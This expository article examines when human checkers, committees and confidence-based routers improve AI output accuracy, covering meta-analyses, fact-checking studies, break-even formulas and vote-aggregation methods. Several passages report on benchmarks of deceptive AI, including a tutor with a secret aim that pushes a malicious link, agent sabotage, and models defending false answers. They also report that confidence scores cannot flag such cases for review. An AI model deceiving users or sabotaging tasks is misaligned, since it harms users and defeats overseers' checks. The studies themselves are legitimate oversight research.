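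The same researchers ran the experiment with bird photographs and another mock AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. The AI usually confused two kinds of woodpecker that people could tell apart by looking. A worker who noticed this kind of mistake also knew the right answer, whereas one who suspected a mistake about a hotel review could only guess. The benefit of a human check may therefore depend on both people's overall accuracy and whether they can see the evidence for themselves.

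### One person with an adviser, or a crowd of checkers

In more than 95% of the systems in these experiments, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which differs from a crowd check. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed individual people's scores, so their averages don't show how well the same people would have done by voting as a committee.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded more details of the study designs in the same 74 papers. According to their preprint's supplement, participants saw the AI's output while deciding in 236 of the 370 cases. In another 114, they answered first and could then revise. In the remaining 20, they had to ask for the output, wait for it, or receive it only when the AI judged it necessary. In only two cases, the system acted on its own answer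 unless a person vetoed it, which is the design closest to a check before delivery. None of the 370 cases came from a system in everyday use.

Neither team recorded whether several people judged the same output, so their data don't show how many experiments used a crowd of checkers. The meta-analysis is good evidence about one person taking advice from an AI, but weaker evidence about committees.

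Most of the experiments also involved choosing among fixed options or giving a number. On these decision tasks, the average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.27. On tasks where people wrote or made something, it was +0.19, but that average comes from only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. The losses may therefore apply more to workers who approve or reject outputs, which is a decision task, than to those who rewrite captions, which is closer to creation.

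Even so, correcting an AI's work isn't always better than starting afresh, although it was for Kamar and Manikonda's captions. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Vivian Lai and colleagues in which people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote without it. Adding an editor would therefore help an operator who was using the AI alone, but giving the AI's drafts to people who were already writing summaries would lower quality.

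### Whether people could learn to check better

Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Berger and colleagues argue that the meta-analysis therefore underestimates what people and AI can achieve together.

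Their reanalysis weakly supports this. The average effect against the better party was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The Bayes factor for a difference between the two is 2.36, which means the data are a little over twice as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. The evidence is stronger for experiments in which the AI also explained its answers, where the average was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, with a Bayes factor of 21. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people can find out that it was wrong.

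The positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes. No experiment compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Learning might also stop checkers from making the results worse but not help them improve on the AI. In three studies with records for each item, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had useful information about it. If the AI is better on nearly every item, a checker who learns this will approve nearly everything, so the result will be about as accurate as the AI alone, and the operator will also have to pay the checker. To improve on the AI, checkers have to learn where it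 fails and know the right answers in those cases.

It is also harder to give checkers feedback outside an experiment, because nobody has reference answers for new outputs. An operator could mix in old items with known answers, but this training would help checkers with new items only if the AI fails on them in similar ways.

### The price of a check and the price of an error

Gilardi and colleagues' figures imply that each label from a crowd worker costs about nine cents. At that price, having three workers check each of a million outputs would cost $270,000, and the operator would pay this even if the checks made the results less accurate. Checks also take time. In a study by He and colleagues, workers finished each batch of 50 abstracts within a day, which is fast enough for building a dataset but not for a user waiting for a reply.

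This reasoning treats all errors as equally bad. A reviewer of the meta-analysis objected, in comments published in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly because of rare, serious errors. The reviewer wrote that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system, and that average performance doesn't capture the benefit of preventing such errors. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and suggested measures that account for the severity of different errors.

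Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 contain errors that would cost $5,000 each. Checkers catch six of these but also reject 200 good outputs, which cost $5 each to redo. If each wrong rejection counts as an error, accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 98%. But the check prevents $30,000 of damage and costs $2,000, half for redoing outputs and half for paying checkers ten cents per output. The operator is $28,000 better off despite the lower accuracy. If each error cost only $5, the same check would save $30 and still cost $2,000.

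The example assumes that checkers catch six of the ten serious errors. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether crowd workers would, because it measured average performance. If they caught none, the operator would lose $2,000 and still suffer all the damage.

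## The view that people should check only selected outputs

Supporters of routing accept that a strong AI beats crowd workers on average, but they claim that people still add accuracy if they receive the items on which they are more likely than the AI to be right. Suppose an AI is right 88% of the time and a committee of crowd workers is right 80% of the time. If the committee answered everything, accuracy would fall by eight percentage points. But if the AI is right on only 60% of some group of items and the committee is right on 71% of them, the committee should answer those items and the AI should answer the rest.

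Checking only selected outputs works if there is a group of outputs where human checking improves results, and if the system can identify those outputs before anyone knows the right answers. A study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind found such a group. A later test on harder and more varied questions found very little that a system could use to decide which outputs to send to people.

### How a router decides

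Most routers work from the AI's confidence. Building one takes four steps:

1. Obtain a confidence score for each answer. The designer can ask the model how sure it is, or put the same question to it many times and count how often the most common answer comes up.
2. Calibrate the score on items with reference answers. If the model was right on only 70% of the items to which it gave 90% confidence, the designer replaces 90% with 70%.
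3. Choose a threshold on these training items. The designer tries many thresholds, works out how accurate the system would have been if people had answered everything below each one, and keeps the best.
4. Test the router on new items. The threshold that did best on the training items was probably also lucky there, so its score on them is too flattering.

The best threshold also depends on what a check costs. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, a check costs 10 cents, and people are right 70% of the time on the items they check. Sending them an item is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being right is below 60%, because the check must raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points to be worth more than 10 cents.

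Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the router will find errors. Two perfectly calibrated models could each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. If Model A reports 80% confidence in every answer, a confidence threshold can only send people all 100 answers or none. Suppose Model B reports 95% confidence in 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% confidence in the other 20, of which 4 are right. People who check only Model B's 20 low-confidence answers will see 16 of its 20 errors.

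Model B's scores have discrimination, meaning that they separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and Model B's is about 0.88. Calibration can fix the scores of a model that has good discrimination but is overconfident, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same score.

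### Routing rules

A single threshold is the simplest rule, but there are others:

| Rule | When the system uses the human answer | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | The AI's confidence is below a set level | The AI's confidence |
| Comparison | People's confidence is at least as high as the AI's | Human answers to every item |
| Threshold plus comparison | The AI's confidence is below a set level and no higher than people's | Human answers to low-confidence items |
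| Learning to defer | A trained model predicts that people will do better on this item | Past items with AI, human and reference answers |

A single threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't account for how well people can answer a particular item. If the AI is unsure about a chemistry problem, the crowd probably is too, so sending it to them doesn't help. Comparing the AI's confidence with people's can avoid this mistake, but people have to answer an item before they can say how sure they are, so the comparison alone saves no human work. Adding a threshold reduces that work because people then answer only the items on which the AI has low confidence.

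People's confidence also needs calibration. In the study by Xu and colleagues, it differed from their accuracy by an average of about 16 percentage points before adjustment and about 4 points afterwards.

With learning to defer, the router can use the content of the item as well as the confidence scores. It might learn that people do well on questions about jokes and badly on long calculations. It needs a large record of human answers to learn this, and the record goes out of date if people's skills change. *Human-AI Complementarity* makes this objection to the standard versions, which treat human skill as fixed. Neither that study nor the one by Xu and colleagues trained a router of this kind, so their results apply only to the simpler rules.

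### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

The best evidence for routing comes from *Human-AI Complementarity*. In it, Jain and colleagues had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference answer.

The AI verifier was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The researchers trained it to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web for evidence, pick out quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. The researchers also had 475 workers from Prolific judge the same sentences without AI help, about five or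 six people per sentence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual workers on 75.1%. Committees did better than individuals, although the paper gives their accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another. The researchers then used the committee's answer for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the committees 71.3%. The committees therefore got about 30 more sentences right, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 89.3%.

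The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result, so the gain is probably a little smaller than it looks. The gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold, though, because a range of thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI.

Next, they tried to make people better at the 280 difficult sentences by showing them parts of the AI's output. Each of ten groups, with about 72 workers on average, saw something different. The table shows how often individual workers in three of the groups were right:

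| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the paper's other figures. Workers who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning tended to accept them. This helped when the AI was right, but the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, which removed most of the benefit. The quotations helped workers when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They were the only form of help that was clearly better than none.

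Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 68.7%. People in another group, who saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, scored 64.9%, perhaps because they had so much to read. A bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy didn't raise overall accuracy either.

To collect enough answers for committees, the researchers offered the version with quotations to all previous participants. Committees got 84.5% of the 280 sentences right, and the whole system reached 91.3%, the study's best result. Practice may explain part of that result. Individual workers without AI help scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences in a later wave, up from 67.3% in the earlier one. When the system routed sentences to these more practiced workers, its accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations, a negligible difference. Showing them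 the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy to 70.0%.

Routing beat the AI in every wave, and AI help was useful only to the less experienced workers. To repeat this result, an operator may do better to keep the same workers than to build them an assistant.

### Passing difficult items from model to model

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a system in which a small language model answers each question first. If confidence in its answer is low, a model eight times its size takes over. A human expert receives the questions on which the system is too uncertain.

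The cascade scores an answer by asking a model whether it is correct and measuring the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no". A statistical model fitted to 100 questions converts this score into a calibrated probability and estimates how uncertain that probability is. The cascade sends the question to the larger model if the probability is low, and to the expert if the probability is very uncertain. Oddly, if the larger model's estimated chance of being right is 50% and that estimate has little uncertainty, the user gets the larger model's answer without the expert seeing the question.

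The cascade adjusts its thresholds to minimize a total called system risk:

*risk = chance of delivering a wrong answer + charge for computing + 0.1 × chance of asking the expert*

The penalty for asking the expert is therefore a tenth of the penalty for an error. If the expert is always right and computing costs are ignored, asking is worthwhile whenever the AI's chance of being wrong is above 10%. In a simulation with 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, the cascade had a lower total risk on three datasets than either model alone with the same option to ask the expert. The advantage was unclear on the fourth, a set of US medical exam questions, probably because the confidence scores were poor.

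However, the experiment involved no real experts. When the cascade deferred to an expert, the simulation supplied the reference answer. The experiment is therefore evidence that a system can learn when to defer, but not that people would answer correctly.

Disagreement between models can also replace a confidence score. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tower of Babel in Cross-Cultural Communication*, studied 70,614 comments on the Chinese social network RedNote, where foreign newcomers had asked for Chinese names. Five models from different companies independently extracted each suggested name and any explanation given for it, and the most common output became the answer. In a random sample of 5,000 comments, 95.88% of these answers were right. After people corrected the answers on which the five models had not all agreed, accuracy rose to 99.66%.

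Two of the researchers produced the reference answers for the sample, and four coders who knew the guidelines and the data well corrected the remaining comments. None of them were crowd workers. The coders reviewed about 22,000 comments, roughly a third of the total, and fixed 2,535 errors.

The 99.66% accuracy also depends on perfect review. The models' majority answer was wrong on 206 of the 5,000 comments. The models disagreed on 189 of these, so a person would see them. On the other 17, or 0.34% of the sample, all five models gave the same wrong output. Accuracy would therefore reach 99.66% only if reviewers fixed all 189 errors and spoiled none of the 930 correct answers they would also review. Careful coders might come close to that, but a less careful crowd could introduce enough new errors to cancel much of the gain.

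The choice of models also mattered, because copies of a model tend to repeat its mistakes. When Feng and colleagues used five copies of one model instead, all five agreed on 283 of their 386 wrong answers, so reviewing the disagreements raised accuracy only from 92.28% to 94.34%.

### A wider test

In all of these studies, the AI did one kind of task or answered multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues compiled 1,886 questions from nine sources to test whether routing also works across different kinds of task. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence each time. More than 420 people recruited on Prolific answered the same questions and said how sure they were.

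The researchers followed all four steps. After removing one set of questions that the AI found too easy, they used 40% of the rest to calibrate the scores and choose thresholds, and the other 60% for testing. Calibration reduced the average gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy from about 18 points to about 8. The last column of this table shows the result of a rule with two thresholds, which uses the human answer only when the AI's confidence is low and people's confidence is high:

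| Questions | Number | AI | Committee | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 180 | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 180 | 80.6% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 61.6% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 68.2% | 44.3% | 69.3% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 88 | 19.3% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
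| AI tutor with a secret aim (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 57.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| AI that defends false answers (Web of Lies) | 60 | 81.7% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |

The whole gain was four more correct answers, three about facts and one about science, out of about 85 questions where a gain was possible. A threshold plus comparison also scored 69.3%, and a single threshold scored 69.2%, one correct answer fewer.

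The router missed the right questions, but people also did no better than the AI on the questions where it was least confident. Xu and colleagues looked separately at these 122 test questions and found that the AI got 37.7% right and unaided committees got 35.2%. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people were about 11 points better than the AI where its confidence was low. This is probably because anyone can look up a sentence about lake algae, whereas many questions that are hard for GPT-5-mini are also hard for people.

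Even so, people and the AI often succeeded on different questions within this group. An oracle would have scored 53.3%, almost 16 points more than the AI. The best rule, a threshold plus comparison, scored 41.8%, or five more right answers than the AI gave. The rule with two thresholds scored 36.1%, less than the AI alone. With only 69 training questions for choosing the thresholds, differences like these may be due to chance.

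### Two candidate answers and smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping workers with the low-confidence questions. In one, workers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of this gain came from accepting suggestions when the AI was right. On those questions, workers' accuracy rose by 17.4 points, to 60.9%. On the questions that the AI got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance. With the suggestions, an average worker gave wrong answers to 18 of the 46 questions that the AI got right and right answers to about 19 of the 76 that it got wrong, so the worker's total score was almost the same as the AI's. Workers also tended to focus on the first suggestion and neglect the second, even when the second was right.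 When the researchers added routing and scored the full test set, the result was again 69.3%.

In the other method, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, nine on average, and asked people for help with those on which its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers into one. On 20 questions that require several separate facts, this raised committees' accuracy from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the AI alone.

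But the method failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, the supposed topic, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On the 12 science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, partly because the AI answered some of the smaller questions wrongly with high confidence, so nobody had to review them. Overall, committees using this method got 29.5% of the low-confidence questions right, a lower share than committees with no help.

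These results do not show how well routing to experts would work. The participants had experience in evaluating AI, but the researchers did not recruit them for their knowledge of chemistry or physics. Someone with a doctorate in the right field might correct many of the AI's science errors, but would cost much more. GPT-5-mini may also have had an advantage, since many of the questions were public and could have been in its training data.

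### Why confident mistakes escape review

A router that uses confidence can't separate confident wrong answers from confident right ones, which is a serious limit even when the confidence scores are good. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. Its confidence was above the threshold on about 125 of these, so more than half of the errors never reached a person. Even perfect checkers could have raised the system's accuracy to only about 93.5%.

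A higher threshold would send people more of these errors, but also many more right answers. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences above the threshold, which is higher than either published figure for the committees' accuracy. If people had answered all of those sentences too, they would have introduced more errors than they corrected.

Confidence scores were least useful on the questions that matter most for safety. Across questions from all eight datasets, the best scores that Xu and colleagues tested had an AUROC of about 0.8. On the deception questions, all 39 scoring methods had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. On the sabotage questions, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time while reporting high confidence. Routing gained nothing from people's answers to the sabotage questions, even though the published figures imply that only the people were right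 on about 14 of the 64 in the test set, or 22%, compared with an average of 8.9%.

A router could also sort questions by type instead of by confidence, and send each type to whichever does better on it, people or the AI. Xu and colleagues noticed that all 12 factual questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup, while the AI was better at combining several facts. In the conversations with a deceptive tutor, people caught attempts to manipulate the user, such as steering the talk toward a researcher's email address, and the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. These patterns come from a small number of answers that the researchers had already seen, and they haven't tested them on new ones. They also suggest measuring activity inside the model for signs that it is confidently wrong.

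Comparing several different models can expose some of these mistakes, as it did with the RedNote comments, but only if at least one model gives a different answer.

### Using a few checks to measure accuracy

An operator who can't afford enough checks to improve a system may still be able to measure its accuracy, which requires checking a random selection of outputs. If the fact-checking team had checked only low-confidence sentences, they would have concluded that the AI was right 60.5% of the time, when the true figure was 87.7%.

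The random sample of RedNote comments is an example of such an audit. With 5,000 comments, the estimate of 95.88% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. With 500, the margin would have been about 1.7 points, which is precise enough for many purposes and takes a tenth of the work. The margin depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so 500 checks give nearly the same precision for a million outputs as for 70,000. But Feng and colleagues also used their sample to find errors and improve their instructions to the models, so the accuracy on new comments may be lower, and a proper audit would need a sample that nobody has used for development.

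The checkers' own mistakes also distort the estimate. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and checkers misjudge one in ten of its right answers and one in ten of its wrong ones. They will approve 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the outputs, and the AI will look much worse than it is. If the operator knows the checkers' error rates from items with reference answers, the calculation can be reversed:

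*true accuracy = (share approved − share of wrong answers approved) ÷ (share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved)*

Here that gives (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 95%. Checkers who are too inaccurate to correct the AI can therefore still help measure its accuracy, as long as their error rates are known and stay the same.

Audits and routing also work well together. An operator who already pays people to check low-confidence outputs can add a small random sample of the confident ones, then combine the two results, weighted by group size. Only these extra checks can show how many confident mistakes reach users.

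### An experiment that could settle the question

The two main studies of routing with real people disagree, and they differ in their tasks, models and workers, so it's hard to say why. A better experiment would use a current model and several tasks for which companies actually employ checkers. The researchers would fix the router and its threshold in advance, using separate items. They would then compare four systems on the same new items:

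- the AI alone
- the AI with people answering the items that the router selects
- the AI with people answering the same number of items chosen at random
- the AI with a second model, instead of people, answering the items that the router selects

The random selection would show whether the router is selecting the right items. The second model would show whether people are needed, since a stronger AI might fix many low-confidence items more cheaply. Running the experiment with both crowd workers and experts would show whether the small gains so far are due to poor routing or to the people doing the checking.

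The experiment would also have to be large. Xu and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 1,500 questions to detect a gain of about 1.6 points, the size found in the fact-checking study. They had 952 test questions and found a gain of 0.4 points, which a study of that size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting. If routing changes the correctness of 2% of answers and the net gain is 0.4 points, an experiment needs about 10,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Having three people answer every question would take 30,000 human judgements, but most of these could be avoided by collecting human answers only for the items that the router or the random draw selects.

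## How accurate and how independent checkers must be

In the simplest complete check, a checker approves or rejects each AI output, and a second person redoes the rejected ones without seeing the AI's version. Four numbers determine whether this makes the results more accurate:

- *a*, the AI's accuracy
- *s*, the share of the AI's errors that the checker rejects
- *f*, the share of the AI's right outputs that the checker rejects
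- *r*, the accuracy of the redo

The check fixes an output when the AI was wrong, the checker noticed and the redo is right. This happens for a share (1 − *a*)*sr* of all outputs. It spoils an output when the AI was right, the checker rejected it anyway and the redo is wrong, which happens for a share *af*(1 − *r*). In every other case, the final output is right or wrong just as the AI's was. The change in accuracy is therefore:

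*gain = (1 − a)sr − af(1 − r)*

If the checker catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of right outputs, and the redo is right 80% of the time, the results are:

| AI accuracy | Errors fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 points | 0.9 points | +4.7 points |
| 98% | 1.12 points | 0.98 points | +0.14 points |
| 99% | 0.56 points | 0.99 points | −0.43 points |

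The people are equally good in all three rows. The gain turns into a loss because a better AI leaves them fewer errors to find and more right outputs to reject by mistake. Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even point:

*break-even AI accuracy = sr ÷ [sr + f(1 − r)]*

Here the break-even point is 0.56 ÷ 0.57, or 98.2%. Near this point, wrong rejections matter more than missed errors. A checker who caught every error would raise the break-even point only to 98.8%, while one who still caught 70% but rejected half as many right outputs would raise it to 99.1%.

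The same thing can happen when a model does the checking. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared AI reviewers that could send an answer back for revision. A model that reviewed its own answers caught the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the right answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. Self-review would have done more damage if the revising model had not returned 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged; the other 3 became wrong. A person who redoes the work without seeing the original cannot leave a right answer unchanged in this way. If checkers rejected 35% of right outputs and the redo was right 80% of the time, the check would reduce accuracy for any AI that was already more than 92% accurate, even if the checkers caught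 every error.

A check that raises accuracy may still cost too much, which is why a router's best threshold depends on the price of a check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the general rule. If *q* is the probability that an output is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *e* the chance that the output is wrong after the review, then a review is worthwhile only if:

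*q < 1 − e − c/L*

If a review costs 10 cents and 5% of reviewed outputs are still wrong, it is worth reviewing an output when an error would cost $1 and the output's chance of being right is below 85%. For a $10 error, the threshold is 94%. It never exceeds 95%, however expensive the error, because 5% of outputs are still wrong after review. A single confidence threshold is therefore a poor choice for a document that contains both a payment amount and a less important detail.

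The designer also has to update *e* as the AI improves. In the example with a redo, 5.3% of outputs are wrong after the check when the AI is 90% accurate, compared with 1.9% when it is 98% accurate.

### When people find the AI's failures hard too

The break-even calculation assumes that the redo is equally accurate on the AI's errors and on its right outputs. If the AI fails mainly on hard items, people will probably fail on many of them too. The gain then needs two redo accuracies, *r₁* for outputs that the AI got wrong and *r₂* for those that it got right:

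*gain = (1 − a)sr₁ − af(1 − r₂)*

Shi and colleagues report that committees that had not seen the AI's answers were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right. With these realistic values and the same checker as before, the gain for an AI that is 90% accurate falls from 4.7 points to 1.5, and the break-even point falls from 98.2% to 95.6%.

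Checkers can also catch a smaller share of errors when the errors are hard to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* with four commercial face recognition algorithms, which give each pair of photographs a similarity score and declare a match if the score is above a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain have higher similarity scores.

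The researchers showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each, without the algorithm's decision. Nine pairs showed different people whom an algorithm would wrongly match at one of three levels of strictness, and the other three showed the same person twice. Volunteers could detect false matches, but they did worse on those that an algorithm would still make at stricter levels. They also detected some algorithms' errors better than others', although the four algorithms had similar accuracy. An operator choosing between two equally accurate algorithms might therefore prefer the one whose errors people detect more easily. However, the comparison between algorithms uses only nine false matches for each, and the researchers chose the most difficult pairs at each level.

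Errors also become rarer as an AI improves, and inspectors miss a larger share of rare targets. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues from this that the cost of verifying very accurate output can rise. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI improves. In the example with an AI that is 98% accurate, checkers need to catch at least 61% of errors to break even, so a drop from 70% to 60% would turn the small gain into a loss.

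### How much voting helps

A designer can improve all of the human figures by asking several people and taking a vote. If each person is right with probability *p*, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, a majority of three is right with probability:

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For *p* = 75%, each term is 42.2%, so the majority is right 84.4% of the time. A majority of five such people would be right 89.6% of the time.

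Small improvements of this kind can raise the break-even point substantially. Suppose three independent checkers vote on each output and three independent people redo each rejected one. The share of errors caught rises from 70% to 78.4%, the share of correct outputs rejected falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the redo's accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%. The break-even point rises from 98.2% to 99.9%. For an AI that is 99% accurate, checking now raises accuracy by 0.63 points instead of lowering it by 0.43, though the operator pays for three times as many judgements per output.

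Voting lowers accuracy if most people are wrong. If three people are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority answer is right only 35% of the time. This may be why committees did slightly worse than individuals on the sabotage questions in the study by Xu and colleagues.

Real committees also gain less than the formula predicts. In the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, committees of five or six would have reached nearly 90% if their members' errors had been independent, but the published figures are 80.6% and 84.7%.

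Differences in difficulty are one likely reason. Suppose four-fifths of items are ordinary and the rest are misleading, and each worker is right on 90% of the ordinary items but only 15% of the misleading ones. The average is still 75%. A majority vote of three workers reaches 79.0%, five reach 79.8%, and larger committees level off at 80%. More votes help on the ordinary items but make a wrong majority more likely on the misleading ones.

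*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version of this limit for two-way votes. As a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent votes a committee is worth:

*effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]*

The correlation is 0 if the voters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong together. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters varies by chance about as much as that of ten independent voters, but the two groups won't necessarily be equally accurate.

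In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to AI verifiers. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

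An operator who replaces a human committee with a panel of models may therefore get fewer independent opinions than the number of models suggests. Kohli's figures for people are higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. But the reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct.

### Estimating each worker's reliability

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Reference answers would show which workers are careful, but operators usually need a committee because they don't have any. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way to estimate the workers' reliability and the right answers together. They developed it for medical records, where several doctors may have recorded different answers from the same patient.

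The method alternates between two estimates:

1. Make a first guess at the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate how often each worker gives each answer to each type of item.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 2 produces a table of error rates for each worker, called a confusion matrix. The table is more informative than a single accuracy score because a worker may be good at recognizing faulty outputs and bad at recognizing good ones. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes that the procedure finds only a locally optimal solution, so a different first guess can lead to a different result.

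Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overturns a majority. They use two abstract categories, which could equally be faulty and good AI outputs. One output in five is faulty, and three workers have judged the same output:

| Worker | Verdict | Share of faulty outputs rejected | Share of good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
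| A | Reject | 75% | 40% |
| B | Reject | 65% | 30% |
| C | Approve | 90% | 20% |

If the output is faulty, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% of outputs that are faulty gives 0.00975. The same calculation for a good output gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the output is faulty is therefore 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three workers rejected it. A and B reject many good outputs, so their rejections are weak evidence, and C, who accepted it, would probably have noticed a fault.

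The method also copes with some kinds of bad worker. Someone who rejects 90% of all outputs, whether good or faulty, has no effect on the result. Someone who always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly is as useful as someone who is always right, because the method learns to reverse the answers. But if too many workers always answer wrongly, the method can't tell which group is right.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the method's key assumption is that workers' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Hard items violate this assumption. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which several of the people marking names in texts tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names. When most workers make the same mistake, the method is likely to accept their answer as the true label and lower its estimate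 of the accuracy of anyone who got the item right.

In Kohli's tests on panels of AI judges, neither Dawid and Skene's method nor weighting by accuracy, even with access to the correct answers, closed more than 11% of the gap between the panels' accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Weighting helps when some workers are better than others, but it can't supply an answer that none of the reliable workers gave.

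### Two people and a machine

An AI can also be a member of the committee. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure for yes-or-no decisions in which one person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Every final answer therefore has the support of at least one person.

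With *p* for each person's accuracy and *a* for the AI's, and with all errors independent, the formulas are:

*accuracy = pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a*

*average number of people = 2 − [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)]*

The three terms of the first formula cover the three ways to reach a right answer: the first person and the AI are right, both people are right and the AI is wrong, or the first person is wrong and the AI and the second person are right. The brackets in the second formula contain the chance that the first person and the AI agree, in which case no second person has to be paid.

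If people are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree's accuracy is 60% + 11.25% + 15% = 86.25%, and it needs an average of 1.35 people per decision. A three-person vote that stops when the first two agree is 84.4% accurate and needs an average of 2.375 people. The tree is more accurate than this vote whenever the AI is more accurate than a single person.

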